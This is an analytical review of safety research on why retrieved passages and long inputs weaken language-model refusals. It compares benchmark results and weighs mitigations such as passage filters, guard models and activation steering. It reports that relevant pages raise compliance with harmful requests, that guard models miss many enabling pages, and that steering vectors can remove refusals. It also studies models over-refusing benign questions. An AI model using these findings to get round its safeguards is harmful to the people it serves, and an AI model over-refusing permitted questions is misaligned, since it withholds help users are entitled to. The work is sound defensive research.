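# Mitigations for safety loss in retrieval-augmented and long-input deployments

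## Why retrieved text and long inputs weaken refusals

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) combines a search engine with a language model to answer questions. The search engine finds text relevant to the user's question in a collection of documents, and the system adds that text to the model's input before the model answers. Companies like RAG because it gives a model recent or private material without retraining, and because a model invents fewer facts when its input includes sources. In long-input deployments, there is no search, and the user or the application supplies a whole contract, a pile of reports or the record of a long conversation directly. In both cases, the model's input contains far more text than the question.

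Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, such as those for weapon-making instructions, mostly using the request alone as the input. A model that refuses a request on its own may still answer it when other text surrounds it, even if that text is harmless and nobody has tampered with it. Researchers do not fully agree on why this happens.

### How the input comes together

A RAG system first cuts its documents into passages, usually a paragraph or a few each. When a question arrives, a retriever scores the passages against it. One common retriever, BM25, looks for words that the question and the passage share and gives rare words more weight. The system takes the *k* best passages and pastes them into a template together with an instruction and the question. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, write the result as

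r = G(i ⊕ D_k ⊕ q)

where G is the model, i the instruction, D_k the k passages, q the question, r the response, and ⊕ the template that joins the pieces. Without retrieval this shrinks to r = G(i′ ⊕ q).

Adding retrieval gives the model extra text and also changes the instruction to require that it work from sources. In their experiments, An and colleagues used the instruction "Answer the following question. You should only use the following documents."

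A long-input system puts the whole document into the context (everything the model reads before it answers) instead of using a retriever. The instruction comes before or after the document, and the context can reach hundreds of thousands of tokens, which are words and word fragments. A search agent writes its own queries and may search several times, so its context grows as it works.

### What safety training teaches

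*Llama 2* (2023) describes a typical recipe for safety training. Meta's developers gathered adversarial prompts, paired them with safe answers and fine-tuned the model on the pairs. They also trained a reward model, which scores answers for safety, and used its scores to train the language model on harder prompts. Finally, they generated answers with a line such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of the prompt, and fine-tuned the model to answer that way without the line. The model learns to link a kind of request to a kind of answer, but none of these steps requires reference documents around the request.

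Other developers' training data was much the same. *LongSafety* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that earlier safety work had concentrated on short contexts and neglected long ones. One exception is Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which reports a mitigation against "many-shot" attacks, which fill a long input with examples of harmful compliance, and a separate test on long documents whose contents a user could misuse. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. The company later reported more than 95% reliability in longer conversations for an updated GPT-5, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

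### Four numbers for measuring safety

Suppose a team sends 100 harmful requests and 100 benign ones to a RAG system. A judge, usually another language model, labels 9 of the answers to the harmful requests unsafe, so the *harmful rate* is 9%. The system also refuses 4 of the benign requests, so the *over-refusal* rate is 4%. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) point out in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* that retrieved passages can cause over-refusal as well as the question itself, because a benign question may appear next to text that looks dangerous.

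The team now adds a guard model, a separate classifier that labels texts safe or unsafe, and runs it on all 200 answers. It catches 6 of the 9 unsafe answers, an *unsafe recall* of 67%. It also mislabels 10 of the 191 safe answers as unsafe, a *false alarm* rate of about 5%. A system that refuses everything has a harmful rate of zero, so the harmful rate means little without the over-refusal rate.

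### Safe passages, unsafe answers

An and colleagues asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without retrieval. They asked the questions directly, without trying to trick the models. For each question, BM25 retrieved five passages from about 20 million chunks of English Wikipedia, each at least 1,000 characters long. Meta's guard model, Llama Guard 2, judged the answers. In a check, its judgments matched a second judge's 85% of the time.

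Eight of the eleven models behaved markedly less safely with retrieval. Llama-3-8B's rate of harmful responses rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and it gave unsafe answers in all 16 risk categories, up from 7 without retrieval.

The obvious suspect is the passages themselves. To test that, An and colleagues had Llama Guard 2 and a larger Llama model check each set of five, counted a set as unsafe only if both flagged it, and then corrected false positives by hand. Only 5.3% of the sets contained a harmful answer to the question. The harmful rates for seven of the models, split by the safety of the passages, were:

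| Model | No retrieval | Safe passages | At least one unsafe passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3% | 7.8% | 26.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| Mistral-7B-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |

Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 31.5% of the time when the set of retrieved passages was unsafe and 7.9% of the time when it was safe. But 94.7% of the sets were safe, so they accounted for 81.8% of its unsafe answers. Removing every unsafe passage from the collection would have prevented less than a fifth of them.

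An and colleagues found two patterns in a sample of these cases. In one, the model put harmless facts to harmful use, such as turning a passage about police tracking cars by GPS into advice on using GPS to evade pursuit. In the other, the model added harmful details from its own training, although it had been told to use only the documents. Telling the model that it *may* use its own knowledge barely changed the rate of harmful responses, which suggests that the restriction had little effect.

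Gemma-7B's rate of harmful responses stayed low because the model was bad at the task. It refused 22% of harmless factual questions whose answers were in the passages. Claude-3.5-Sonnet answered harmless questions more accurately than any other model in the group, yet its rate of harmful responses barely changed with retrieval. A model can therefore use retrieval well without becoming much less safe.

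### Controlling what the documents contain

An and colleagues worked with whatever BM25 returned. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, a benchmark from September 2026, choose the documents in advance. They had a Claude model write harmful questions from Wikipedia articles that contain the answers, and they ran 346 of these on five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters under four conditions:

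- no documents at all;
- "oracle": one document, which holds the answer, in full or in part;
- "on-topic": usually three documents on the subject of the question, none of which answers it;
- "random": up to three documents on unrelated, harmless subjects such as birds or gardens.

They then measured how often each model gave the correct answer to the harmful question:

| Model | No documents | Oracle | On-topic | Random |
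|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |

These figures are accuracies, which can differ from harmful rates in either direction. Indira Saravanan and Fraser measured harmful rates by a majority vote of three guard models, which may judge a correct answer harmless because it reads as history or says it is for educational purposes only. Conversely, a response that names a different substance or method from the reference answer may count as inaccurate even if it is harmful. The harmful rates were lower than the accuracies but followed a similar pattern. They were highest with the oracle document for every model. With on-topic documents, Gemma, Llama and Ministral fell back to roughly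 their rate without documents or below it, while Phi stayed slightly above and Qwen well above. When asked how to disperse a chemical agent, Qwen refused if it had no documents, but with on-topic ones it noted that they lacked the information and then listed the steps anyway.

Random documents gave the lowest rates of harmful responses, partly because some refusals were based on missing information rather than danger. When asked about a method for causing fatal car accidents, Phi-4 without documents refused and explained that the request was dangerous. With documents about gardening, it apologised that they did not mention the subject. Both responses count as safe, but the second kind of refusal lasts only until someone supplies a document that covers the subject.

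### Three candidate causes

The simplest explanation is that the documents supply the answer, so the model only needs to copy harmful information, not recall it. The oracle results leave little doubt that this happens and that it is the largest effect when it does. Even Llama-3.1-8B, the second safest model in that group, gave correct harmful answers six times as often. But copying cannot be the only cause, given where most of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers came from.

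An and colleagues suspect that the RAG task itself weakens refusals. On their account, safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but combining information from sources looks like a different, harmless task, and once the model starts, it draws on whatever it knows. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, offer some support from the reverse case. They gave nine models harmful texts with harmless requests, such as to translate or summarize them. On average across the models, 51% of the texts led to a harmful response when the task was translation, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro also often continued with such tasks. Refusal seems to depend a good deal on what the user asks the model to do, and less on what the text contains. The parallel with RAG is loose, however, because the harm here is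 in the text rather than the request. Translating a text the user already has may also do little harm.

*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) provides a cleaner test. It paired harmful requests with fixed, real web pages and scored the answers from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Across eight open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, the mean score was 1.80 without a page. Pasting a relevant page into the prompt raised it to 2.47, and letting the model fetch the same page with a tool raised it to 2.66. When the fetched page was off-topic, the mean was 1.72, close to the score without a page. The models were still told to answer from the page in that case, so the instruction alone cannot explain the higher scores, and the page must also be relevant to the request.

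Retrieved text can weaken refusals even when it warns against the harmful act. Such pages still raised the mean to 2.25. In one case, Qwen2.5-14B refused a bomb-threat request but wrote the threat when given a fire warden's page about evacuation. The pages often lacked the harmful details, and refusals returned when Nawal and colleagues masked the subject's keywords. They propose that a relevant page activates what the model already knows about the subject. This fits the second pattern that An and colleagues found and makes the task-mismatch account more specific, since the innocent-looking task and the relevant text seem to act together. Warning pages mostly had little effect on closed models. The change was less than 0.1 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, but 0.4 and 0.6 for two Gemini models.

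Input length is the remaining possible cause of weaker refusals. As more harmless text is added, a harmful request becomes a smaller share of the input, an effect called dilution, and the model may give the request less weight. For example, a 20-word request next to a 5,400-word document makes up less than 0.4% of the input. Guard models have the same problem with long texts.

A second work titled *LongSafety*, a benchmark by Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), uses inputs of about that length. Each of its 1,543 cases pairs a document, averaging 5,424 words, with an instruction that invites an unsafe answer. Adding the document lowered the share of safe answers for all 16 models. The share fell from 74.2% to 13.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 73.7% to 40.4% for GPT-4o, and from 89.9% to 77.7% for Claude-3.5-haiku.

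Those drops may overstate the document's effect, because the two scores follow different rules. With the document, Lu and colleagues ran each case twice, once with the instruction first and once with it last, and counted the case as safe only if both answers were safe. Without the document, one safe answer was enough. If Llama-3.1-8B had kept its 74.2% in each order, 48.4% of cases would have passed both times even if the failures never overlapped. It scored 13.4%, so the scoring rule can't explain at least 35 points of its 61-point drop. The same calculation gives a minimum of 47.4% for GPT-4o, which scored 40.4%, and 79.8% for Claude-3.5-haiku, which scored 77.7%. For those two models, the scoring rule could account for most of the drop.

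Lu and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of length from that of content by replacing the relevant document with an irrelevant one, or with random words, of the same length. Relevant text reduced safety the most in every model they tested, though the difference was fairly small for the Llama-3.1 models. As the context grew longer, the Llama models became steadily less safe, while the safety of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini dropped sharply with the first 500 words and then hardly changed. So length seems to matter for some models, while for others nearly all the loss of safety comes when relevant text is first added.

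At much greater lengths, the effect differs between models. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave tool-using agents harmful tasks and padded the input with up to 200,000 tokens of random text. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, while GPT-5's stayed very high throughout. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to either about 40% (according to the results section) or about 10% (according to the abstract). Performance on harmless tasks also collapsed in some of these models. A model that stops working because it is confused can look cautious, and the researchers suspect that something other than safety training triggers some of the refusals.

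### Where the two retrieval studies part

An and colleagues found that safe documents make most models more harmful. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found this clearly in one of five models. Both may be right, because "safe documents" meant different things in the two experiments.

An and colleagues' passages were probably closer to the question, because BM25 chose them for the words they shared with it. The on-topic documents in RAG-Safety-Bench can be quite distant. For a question about mixing an incendiary device from petrol, they were articles on non-lethal weapons, a rocket launcher and a mortar. If relevance drives the effect, as Nawal and colleagues found, less relevant documents should produce less of it. The criteria for calling a set safe also differed. An and colleagues called a set unsafe only if two judges agreed, so some partly useful passages may have been counted as safe. Indira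 Saravanan and Fraser threw out any on-topic set that answered the question even in part.

The questions also differ. Many requests in the first study were open-ended, such as "write a guide", and a model can improvise a guide from almost any text. RAG-Safety-Bench excludes requests to generate harmful content and consists of questions about specific facts. If the fact is missing and the model is told to use only the documents, the natural reply is that the documents do not mention it. That may also explain why random text looked harmless here but not for the Llama models of Lu and colleagues. The random condition is also a weak test of length, because in the one example that Indira Saravanan and Fraser print in full, the random documents total about 8,000 characters and the on-topic ones about 34,000.

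The choice of models might also matter, since the two studies have none in common. The closest pair is Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and Meta's work on long-context safety might have made the later model less affected by documents. This is a guess, and the results of Lu and colleagues count against it, since Llama-3.1-8B had the largest fall of the 16 models they tested. Until someone tests the same models with both designs, the relevance of the passages and the form of the questions seem the more likely explanations.

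### Where a measure can act

A request passes through several stages on its way to an answer, and each offers a place to intervene.

1. Between the retriever and the model, a filter can drop harmful passages. This deals with the supplied answer and does nothing about harmless passages on a dangerous subject.
2. Once the input is complete, a guard model can read the request together with the passages and block the pair. The extra text may mislead the guard as well.
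3. In the prompt, the developer can put a safety instruction close to the question, where thousands of words of other material do not separate the two.
4. In training, the developer can add long documents and retrieval-style tasks to the safety data, or reward a search agent for searching and answering safely. This goes at the mismatch directly, but only someone who can change the model's weights can do it.
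5. After the model has answered, output moderation can classify the response before or while the user sees it. The cause of the failure matters less at this point, because the check looks at what came out.

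## Filtering retrieved passages before the model reads them

A passage filter checks retrieved passages before they enter the language model's context and removes or alters the harmful ones. Its potential benefit depends mostly on how many passages in the collection answer harmful questions. If few do, even a perfect filter prevents only a small part of the harm that retrieval adds. A filter could prevent much more if many do, but it would then have to recognise harmful passages that look like ordinary reference material.

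### When the filter runs

A developer can filter all the passages once, when the system indexes the documents, or filter only the few that the retriever returns for each question. Filtering at indexing time adds no delay for the user, but it can mean checking many passages that nobody will ever retrieve. If the retriever returns five passages per question, checking all 20.5 million Wikipedia passages in the collection that An and colleagues used would take as many checks as filtering the results of about 4.1 million questions. For a staff handbook of 2,000 passages, the equivalent is 400 questions.

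A filter that runs at indexing time can only evaluate each passage by itself, because the user hasn't asked a question yet. The developer also has to run it again whenever the safety policy changes. A search agent that reads the live web has no index to clean, so its filter has to run after each search.

The two can also work together if the filter labels passages at indexing time and the search engine applies the labels later. AWS's *Configure and customize queries and response generation* describes how a query in Amazon's Bedrock service can exclude every passage whose metadata has a given value. AWS's examples are genres and dates, but a harm label would work the same way. A company could then hide a passage on toxic chemicals from the public and still show it to its own toxicologists. AWS also describes redacting text before storage, though the purpose is to protect sensitive data.

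Cleaning most of a collection may help less than expected, because retrievers do not pick passages evenly. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026) reports an experiment in which 60% of the documents in a collection were high quality, but only 6% of the retrieved ones were. The low-quality documents used simple, confident language, which the retriever matched more closely to the questions. The experiment concerned quality rather than harm, but the few harmful passages that a filter misses could be over-represented among retrieved passages in the same way.

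### What the filter scores

The filter usually scores each passage and flags any whose score passes a threshold. It can score a passage alone or together with the question.

Guard models are the obvious tool for filtering retrieved passages, but their developers trained them mostly on conversations. An and colleagues checked each retrieved passage by putting it into Llama Guard 2's template after the user's question, where the model's response normally goes. The guard model often flagged harmless documents, so they needed a second judge and manual corrections. Manual correction is workable in a study, but a live system can't wait for a person to review its passages.

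The filter's threshold sets the balance between missed passages and false alarms, and a strict limit on false alarms can let many unsafe passages through. In *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), a fine-tuned safety classifier caught 40.0% of unsafe texts when the threshold allowed 1% false alarms. When the classifier reasoned in writing before its verdict, it caught only 13.8%. This was a general safety classifier rather than a passage filter, so the exact figures may not transfer.

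A passage filter also has several chances to make a mistake on each question. If errors are independent, a filter with a 1% false alarm rate removes at least one of five harmless passages on about 4.9% of questions. With a 5% false alarm rate, this happens on 23% of questions. Harmful passages are also rare in ordinary use. If one passage in 1,000 is harmful and the filter catches 40% of harmful passages with a 1% false alarm rate, it removes about 25 harmless passages for every harmful one.

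### What happens to a flagged passage

The simplest response is to drop the passage and either replace it with the next-best one or continue with fewer. Using fewer passages itself helps a little, since An and colleagues found that models tended to become less safe as the number of documents grew. But even one document could change a model's behaviour markedly, so dropping one passage of five leaves most of the problem.

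Redaction keeps the passage and removes the dangerous parts. Nawal and colleagues tried something close to this on pages that argue against a harmful act. For each of two Qwen models, they took 50 harmful requests for which such a page had made the answer worse, and had GPT-4o replace the dangerous terms in the page with neutral placeholders. They then measured the probability that the model's answer would begin with a refusal:

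| Model | No page | Original page | Redacted page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.81 |

Redaction brought back most of the refusals, but it also left pages on subjects such as explosives of little use for answering innocent questions about them.

The system could instead keep the passage and attach a warning for the model. The same experiments give some reason to doubt that this would work, because the pages already contained warnings and the models still complied more often. Ranking the passage lower is an even milder option, but it only works if enough other passages then score above it. In a small collection, the flagged passage may still be among the top five.

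Some systems shorten every passage, flagged or not, and Nawal and colleagues tested whether this helps. Across six open models, 22.2% of answers to harmful requests scored at least 3 on a five-point harm scale without a retrieved page, and 46.9% did with the full page. Replacing the page with a 400-word summary lowered the full-page rate to 38.9%, and returning only the five chunks that best matched the request lowered it to 45.4%. Only Llama-3.1-8B returned to its no-retrieval level with summaries. A faithful summary keeps the page's subject, which appears to be what weakens refusals.

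### An example: NeMo Guardrails

NeMo Guardrails is an NVIDIA library that puts programmable checks, called rails, around a language model. According to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration*, input rails run when the user's message arrives, retrieval rails after retrieval, and output rails after the model responds. A retrieval rail can reject a passage or alter it, and NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails* gives masking sensitive data as an example of an alteration.

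NVIDIA's *Configuration YAML Schema Reference* names only one ready-made retrieval flow, "check retrieval sensitive data", which looks for private data, not harmful content. The developer lists the kinds of data to look for, such as names or credit card numbers, and sets a score threshold and a masking character. NVIDIA's example for user input uses a threshold of 0.2 and an asterisk. The reference lists the flows that call Llama Guard or NVIDIA's own content-safety model only under input and output.

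A developer who wants to filter harmful passages therefore has to write a custom retrieval flow or filter the passages before passing them to the library. Filtering them beforehand is straightforward, because the library accepts passages retrieved separately, as NVIDIA's *Retrieval-Augmented Generation* explains.

Filtering passages takes hardware and time. In a guide to its RAG blueprint, NVIDIA asks for a dedicated GPU with at least 48 GB of memory to run its 8-billion-parameter content-safety model. The guide uses that model on inputs and outputs, but a passage filter built on it would need similar hardware. For input checks, NVIDIA offers a way to hide the delay by having the main model start its answer while the check runs, then discarding the answer if the request turns out to be unsafe. This is harder with a passage filter, because the prompt depends on which passages pass the filter.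 The system would have to start with the unfiltered passages and begin again whenever the filter removed one. The library can also cache a guard model's earlier results, which can save some work. Caching helps most when the filter scores passages alone, because the same passage recurs more often than the same passage paired with the same question.

### The ceiling on the benefit

An and colleagues did not test a filter, but their figures show roughly how much a perfect one could do. Let *p* be the share of harmful questions for which the retriever returns at least one harmful passage. Let *h_u* be the harmful rate for those questions and *h_s* the harmful rate for the rest. For Llama-3-8B, the overall rate is

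h = p × h_u + (1 − p) × h_s = 0.053 × 31.5% + 0.947 × 7.9% ≈ 9.2%

A perfect filter removes every harmful passage and nothing else. Assume that the affected questions then behave like the questions that had safe passages all along. Their harmful rate falls from 31.5% to 7.9%, and the overall rate falls by

p × (h_u − h_s) = 0.053 × 23.6 ≈ 1.3 percentage points

to 7.9%. Over the 5,592 questions, that is about 70 fewer unsafe answers out of roughly 510. Without retrieval, Llama-3-8B's harmful rate was 0.3%, so a perfect filter would undo only about a seventh of the increase.

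The assumption could be wrong in either direction. If the model refused every affected question once the filter removed the harmful passage, the overall rate would drop to 7.5%, and the filter would have prevented 18% of the unsafe answers. I expect instead that the filter would prevent fewer unsafe answers than the assumption implies.

Most of the harmful sets concerned malware, one of Llama-3-8B's weakest areas even without retrieval. The harmful rate on those questions might therefore stay above 7.9% with safe passages, which would make the gain smaller.

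The same calculation for other models gives:

| Model | Harmful rate with retrieval | After a perfect filter | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-V0.3 | 37.1% | 35.0% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 12.8% | 11.4% | 11% |
| Llama-3-8B | 9.2% | 7.9% | 14% |
| Llama-3-70B | 8.4% | 6.9% | 18% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 1.0% | 0.7% | 32% |

Filtering out harmful passages tends to reduce unsafe answers by a larger proportion in safer models. These models give fewer unsafe answers when the passages are harmless, so harmful passages account for a larger share of the unsafe answers they do give. The absolute reduction is small for all five models.

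A passage filter cannot prevent unsafe responses that the model produces from harmless passages. In one case, the retriever returned a document explaining why some people deny climate change and how to answer them, and the model used it to write a speech promoting denial.

### When the collection holds the answer

The 5.3% figure comes from one encyclopaedia and one set of questions. In RAG-Safety-Bench, Indira Saravanan and Fraser made sure that every harmful question had a document with at least part of the answer, so *p* is 100%. Comparing results for their answer-bearing documents with results for their on-topic ones suggests what a perfect filter could do there. Llama-3.1-8B answered 41.3% of harmful questions correctly with the answer-bearing documents and 4.3% with the on-topic ones. Phi-4-14B had the smallest relative drop of the five models, but still gave about 69% fewer correct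 answers.

The two conditions also differ in the number of documents, and the figures measure accuracy rather than harm, so this comparison doesn't quite test filtering. But the gap is so large that removing the right document would almost certainly help a great deal.

The two studies' results are consistent if *p*, the share of harmful questions that the collection answers, varies. With Llama-3.1-8B's gap of 37 points, a filter would prevent correct harmful answers to about 2% of questions if the collection answered 5.3% of them, and to 18.5% if it answered half. A developer can estimate *p* before building anything by running harmful questions through the retriever and checking how many of the results contain an answer. *p* would probably be near zero for a staff handbook and much higher for a chemistry library or the open web.

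Large collections also contain repeated information. If two retrieved passages contain the same answer, the filter has to catch both. If its errors are independent, a filter that catches 40% of such passages would catch both only 16% of the time.

### Why that passage is hard to catch

One question in RAG-Safety-Bench asks what to mix with petrol to make an incendiary device, and Wikipedia's article on the M47 bomb contains the answer. The article is military history, and it becomes harmful only as the answer to that question. A reader interested in the weapon or a student writing about the war should still get it.

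A filter that scores only the passage must either keep the article for all these readers and miss the harmful case, or drop it for all of them and remove a legitimate source.

An indexing-time filter might at least find such articles using the procedure with which Indira Saravanan and Fraser built their benchmark. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read each article and decide whether it contained concrete information, such as materials, quantities or procedures, that could help someone cause harm. Merely discussing a dangerous topic did not count. For each article that qualified, the model wrote harmful questions that the article could answer and identified the relevant passages. This produced 987 questions, of which 304 concerned explosives and 135 cyber-attacks. A developer could use the same procedure to label passages in a company's collection, but would need to adjust it. Because Indira Saravanan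 and Fraser wanted a clean benchmark, they told the model to lean towards leaving out an article when in doubt, and a filter built that way would miss borderline passages.

Scoring the passage together with the question is worth doing only when the question looks innocent by itself and the passage makes it dangerous. The question can help distinguish the student from the arsonist, but if it reveals the intent that clearly, the system could refuse it without looking at the passage.

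### A test on real web pages

Nawal and colleagues tested this with Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter guard model from Meta. They first gave it 1,498 web pages they had collected for harmful requests, without the requests themselves. They had already graded each page from 1 (opposes the harmful act) to 5 (directly enables it).

| Stance of the page | Number of pages | Flagged as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
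| 1 (opposes the act) | 320 | 18.8% |
| 2 | 300 | 21.0% |
| 3 (neutral) | 274 | 20.4% |
| 4 | 289 | 27.3% |
| 5 (enables the act) | 315 | 39.4% |

The guard model missed six in ten of the pages that directly enable harm. Nawal and colleagues did not rerun the language models with the flagged pages removed, so they did not measure how often the models responded harmfully after filtering. In their other results, the mean harm score rose from 1.80 without a page to 2.25 with opposing pages and 2.91 with enabling pages. This suggests that a filter that replaced every enabling page with an opposing one would still leave about 40% of the increase caused by enabling pages.

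They then took 577 pairs of a request and a page, using only the pages at the two ends of the scale, and varied what the guard model received. In one version they replaced the harmful request with a neutral instruction to summarize the page. They also added 488 harmless trivia questions with matching pages. The guard model flagged:

| Input to the guard model | Harmful request | Neutral request, same pages | Trivia question and page |
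|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 97.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Page alone | 45.6% | 45.6% | 0.4% |
| Request and page | 86.1% | 35.0% | 0.0% |

For openly harmful requests, checking the page together with the request made detection worse by 11 points. For neutral requests, where a filter might have helped, the combined check caught fewer cases than checking the page alone. These figures suggest that a developer would do better to check the request and the page separately and act if either is unsafe. Some of the neutral cases may not matter much, since summarizing a public warning page does little harm.

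The very low false alarm rate is only partly reassuring because it was measured on trivia pages, which are far from any dangerous subject and therefore easy to recognize as harmless. A harder test would use innocent questions about poisons or explosives, where harmless passages resemble dangerous ones.

The results also depend on the set-up. In the larger audit, Llama Guard 3 flagged 60 of the 320 opposing pages. In the later test, it flagged about 104 of 281 (37.0%). A smaller sample cannot explain a higher count, so the difference probably came from how the guard model received the page. Anyone deploying such a filter should test it in the exact format the live system will use. Nawal and colleagues did not report how long the checks took.

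Other existing data could support better tests. In *Exploiting Instruction-Following Retrievers for Malicious Information Retrieval*, BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy (2025) mixed benign passages with harmful ones that an unaligned model had written to answer malicious questions. These passages would suit a basic test of recall, though openly harmful text is probably easier to flag than an encyclopaedia article. RAG-Safety-Bench would be a harder test. Its documents that contain answers could be used to measure unsafe recall, and its on-topic documents could be used to measure false alarms on closely related subjects.

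### Filters against planted documents

Many passage filters address a different threat, in which an attacker plants documents in the collection to make the system give a false or malicious answer. TrustRAG, BiRD and ProGRank are defences of this kind.

*BiRD* (2026) compares the ranking of documents for the question with a "backward" ranking for each retrieved document. The two rankings tend to be very similar for planted documents but differ widely for genuine ones. Each document's score has one minus this similarity in the denominator, so it rises steeply as the similarity approaches 1. The filter drops documents that score above a threshold, which developers can set by testing the filter on planted documents generated with known attacks.

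*ProGRank* (2026) instead reranks the passages, using a new score designed to push planted ones down the list. It can use a substitute retriever if the real one is unavailable. Its evaluation separately measures how often planted passages still reach the top results and what happens to the answers.

A filter can change what the model reads without changing its answers much. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* tested several filters with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, and found only marginal benefits. When planted documents made up 10% of the material, the reported rate was 0.093 without a filter and 0.143 with a filter given the exact set of planted documents. At 50%, the rates were 0.110 without the filter and 0.087 with it. These differences are small and inconsistent, and could easily be noise.

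The methods for setting thresholds and lowering ranks also apply to harmful content, as does measuring retrieval and answers separately, but the detection rates do not carry over. *BiRD* relies on traces that an attacker leaves when making a document rank highly for a chosen question, and the article on the M47 bomb is unlikely to contain any. A harm classifier would miss a planted document that gives the wrong date for a meeting, because nothing in it is unsafe. A system that faces both threats needs a separate check for each.

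## Over-refusal and lost answers when context is harmful or filtered

Harmful passages can also make a model refuse harmless questions. For example, it may refuse to explain how doctors evaluate chest pain because one retrieved passage contains instructions for a crime. A filter could remove that passage and restore the answer, but it will sometimes remove a harmless passage needed to answer a question. Whether filtering helps people who ask harmless questions depends on whether it restores answers more often than it removes passages they need.

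### Refusals caused by the passages

Maskey and colleagues measured over-refusal with RAGRefuse, a dataset of 2,970 prompts, 495 of which they kept for testing. Each prompt pairs a question with three, five or seven passages, arranged in one of 15 patterns of benign and harmful text. The prompts cover medicine, chemistry, cybersecurity, law, finance and a mixed "other" group.

A language model wrote the benign questions as safe counterparts to harmful requests. They are plainly innocent, such as how to choose a solvent for a reaction or how to review an investment. The harmful passages are just as easy to recognize, because they are ready-made answers to harmful requests from existing safety datasets rather than encyclopaedia articles that happen to contain something dangerous.

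Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the benign test questions, while Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7%. Llama's refusals rose steeply with the number of harmful passages, and even one harmful passage between two benign ones roughly doubled the rate. Increasing the number of passages from three to seven in the same kind of pattern produced about 20–25% more refusals. The longer sets contain both more harmful passages and more text, so either or both could explain the increase.

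Llama refused questions about chemistry most often, followed by medicine and law, while cybersecurity was among the least affected fields. Qwen refused few questions, mostly about finance. The ranking may partly reflect how harmful the passages were rather than the fields themselves, since a harmful chemistry passage can be instructions for making a bomb, while a harmful finance passage may only explain insider trading. Maskey and colleagues attribute Qwen's low refusal rate to reasoning before it answers, but Qwen1.5-7B is a chat model from early 2024 with no separate reasoning stage, and it may refuse less often on all topics.

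Some of Llama's refusals probably had nothing to do with safety. The prompt instructed the model to use only the information in the passages, and the judge's definition of a refusal included replies that the question cannot be answered. Three of the 15 patterns contain only harmful passages. If each pattern has an equal share of the benign questions, a fifth of those questions came with no benign passage, and a model that followed the prompt should usually have declined them. That could explain up to 20 of the 53.4 percentage points. A judge that separated refusals by reason would help. Indira Saravanan and Fraser used one with categories for safety, missing information and other reasons, and its labels matched those of human annotators 85% of the time.

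RAGRefuse also contains far more harmful text than an ordinary system would retrieve. Only three of the 15 patterns are entirely benign, so about 80% of the prompts include a harmful passage. Llama refused 53.4% of all prompts, so it refused at most about 67% of those with a harmful passage (53.4 / 0.8). If benign questions retrieved harmful passages as often as An and colleagues' harmful questions did (5.3%), those passages would make Llama refuse at most about 3.5% of benign questions.

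### Steering the model towards answering

Maskey and colleagues also tried to reduce over-refusal without retraining the model. Their method, SafeRAG-Steering, edits the model's hidden states, which are the lists of numbers that represent each token at each layer. They begin with two groups of benign questions. The model answered the questions in one group, which had benign passages, and refused those in the other, which had some harmful passages. For each prompt, they take the hidden states at one layer, scale each to length one and average them over the tokens. They then average over each group and subtract:

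v = mean(answered) − mean(refused)

While the model writes a response, the method adds a multiple of this vector to the hidden state of every new token *t*:

h̃_t = h_t + α v

The number α sets the strength of the change. Maskey and colleagues tried values from 0.5 to 2 and concentrated on layers 8 to 23 of the models' 32.

On the test set's 263 benign questions, steering reduced over-refusal from 53.4% (about 140 questions) to 4.3% (about 11) for Llama and from 4.7% to zero for Qwen.

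Maskey and colleagues write that the method preserves legitimate refusals, but their main results cover only benign questions. The test set also has 232 harmful questions, and the results table doesn't include a refusal rate for them after steering. Running the steered models on those questions would show whether they still refuse to answer them.

There are good reasons to expect some loss. Maskey and colleagues chose the layer and strength that most often produced direct answers to benign questions, so a setting that switched off all refusals would have scored best. They also collected harmful questions but left them out of the formula for the vector. The two groups in the formula differ in their passages as well as in the model's response, so the vector may partly represent the absence of harmful text. If so, adding it to every prompt could weaken the signal that makes the model refuse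 a harmful request.

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, steered three open models away from admitting they could not answer, using a vector built only from harmless data. The models then responded to at least 72% of harmful requests, nearly all of which they had previously refused.

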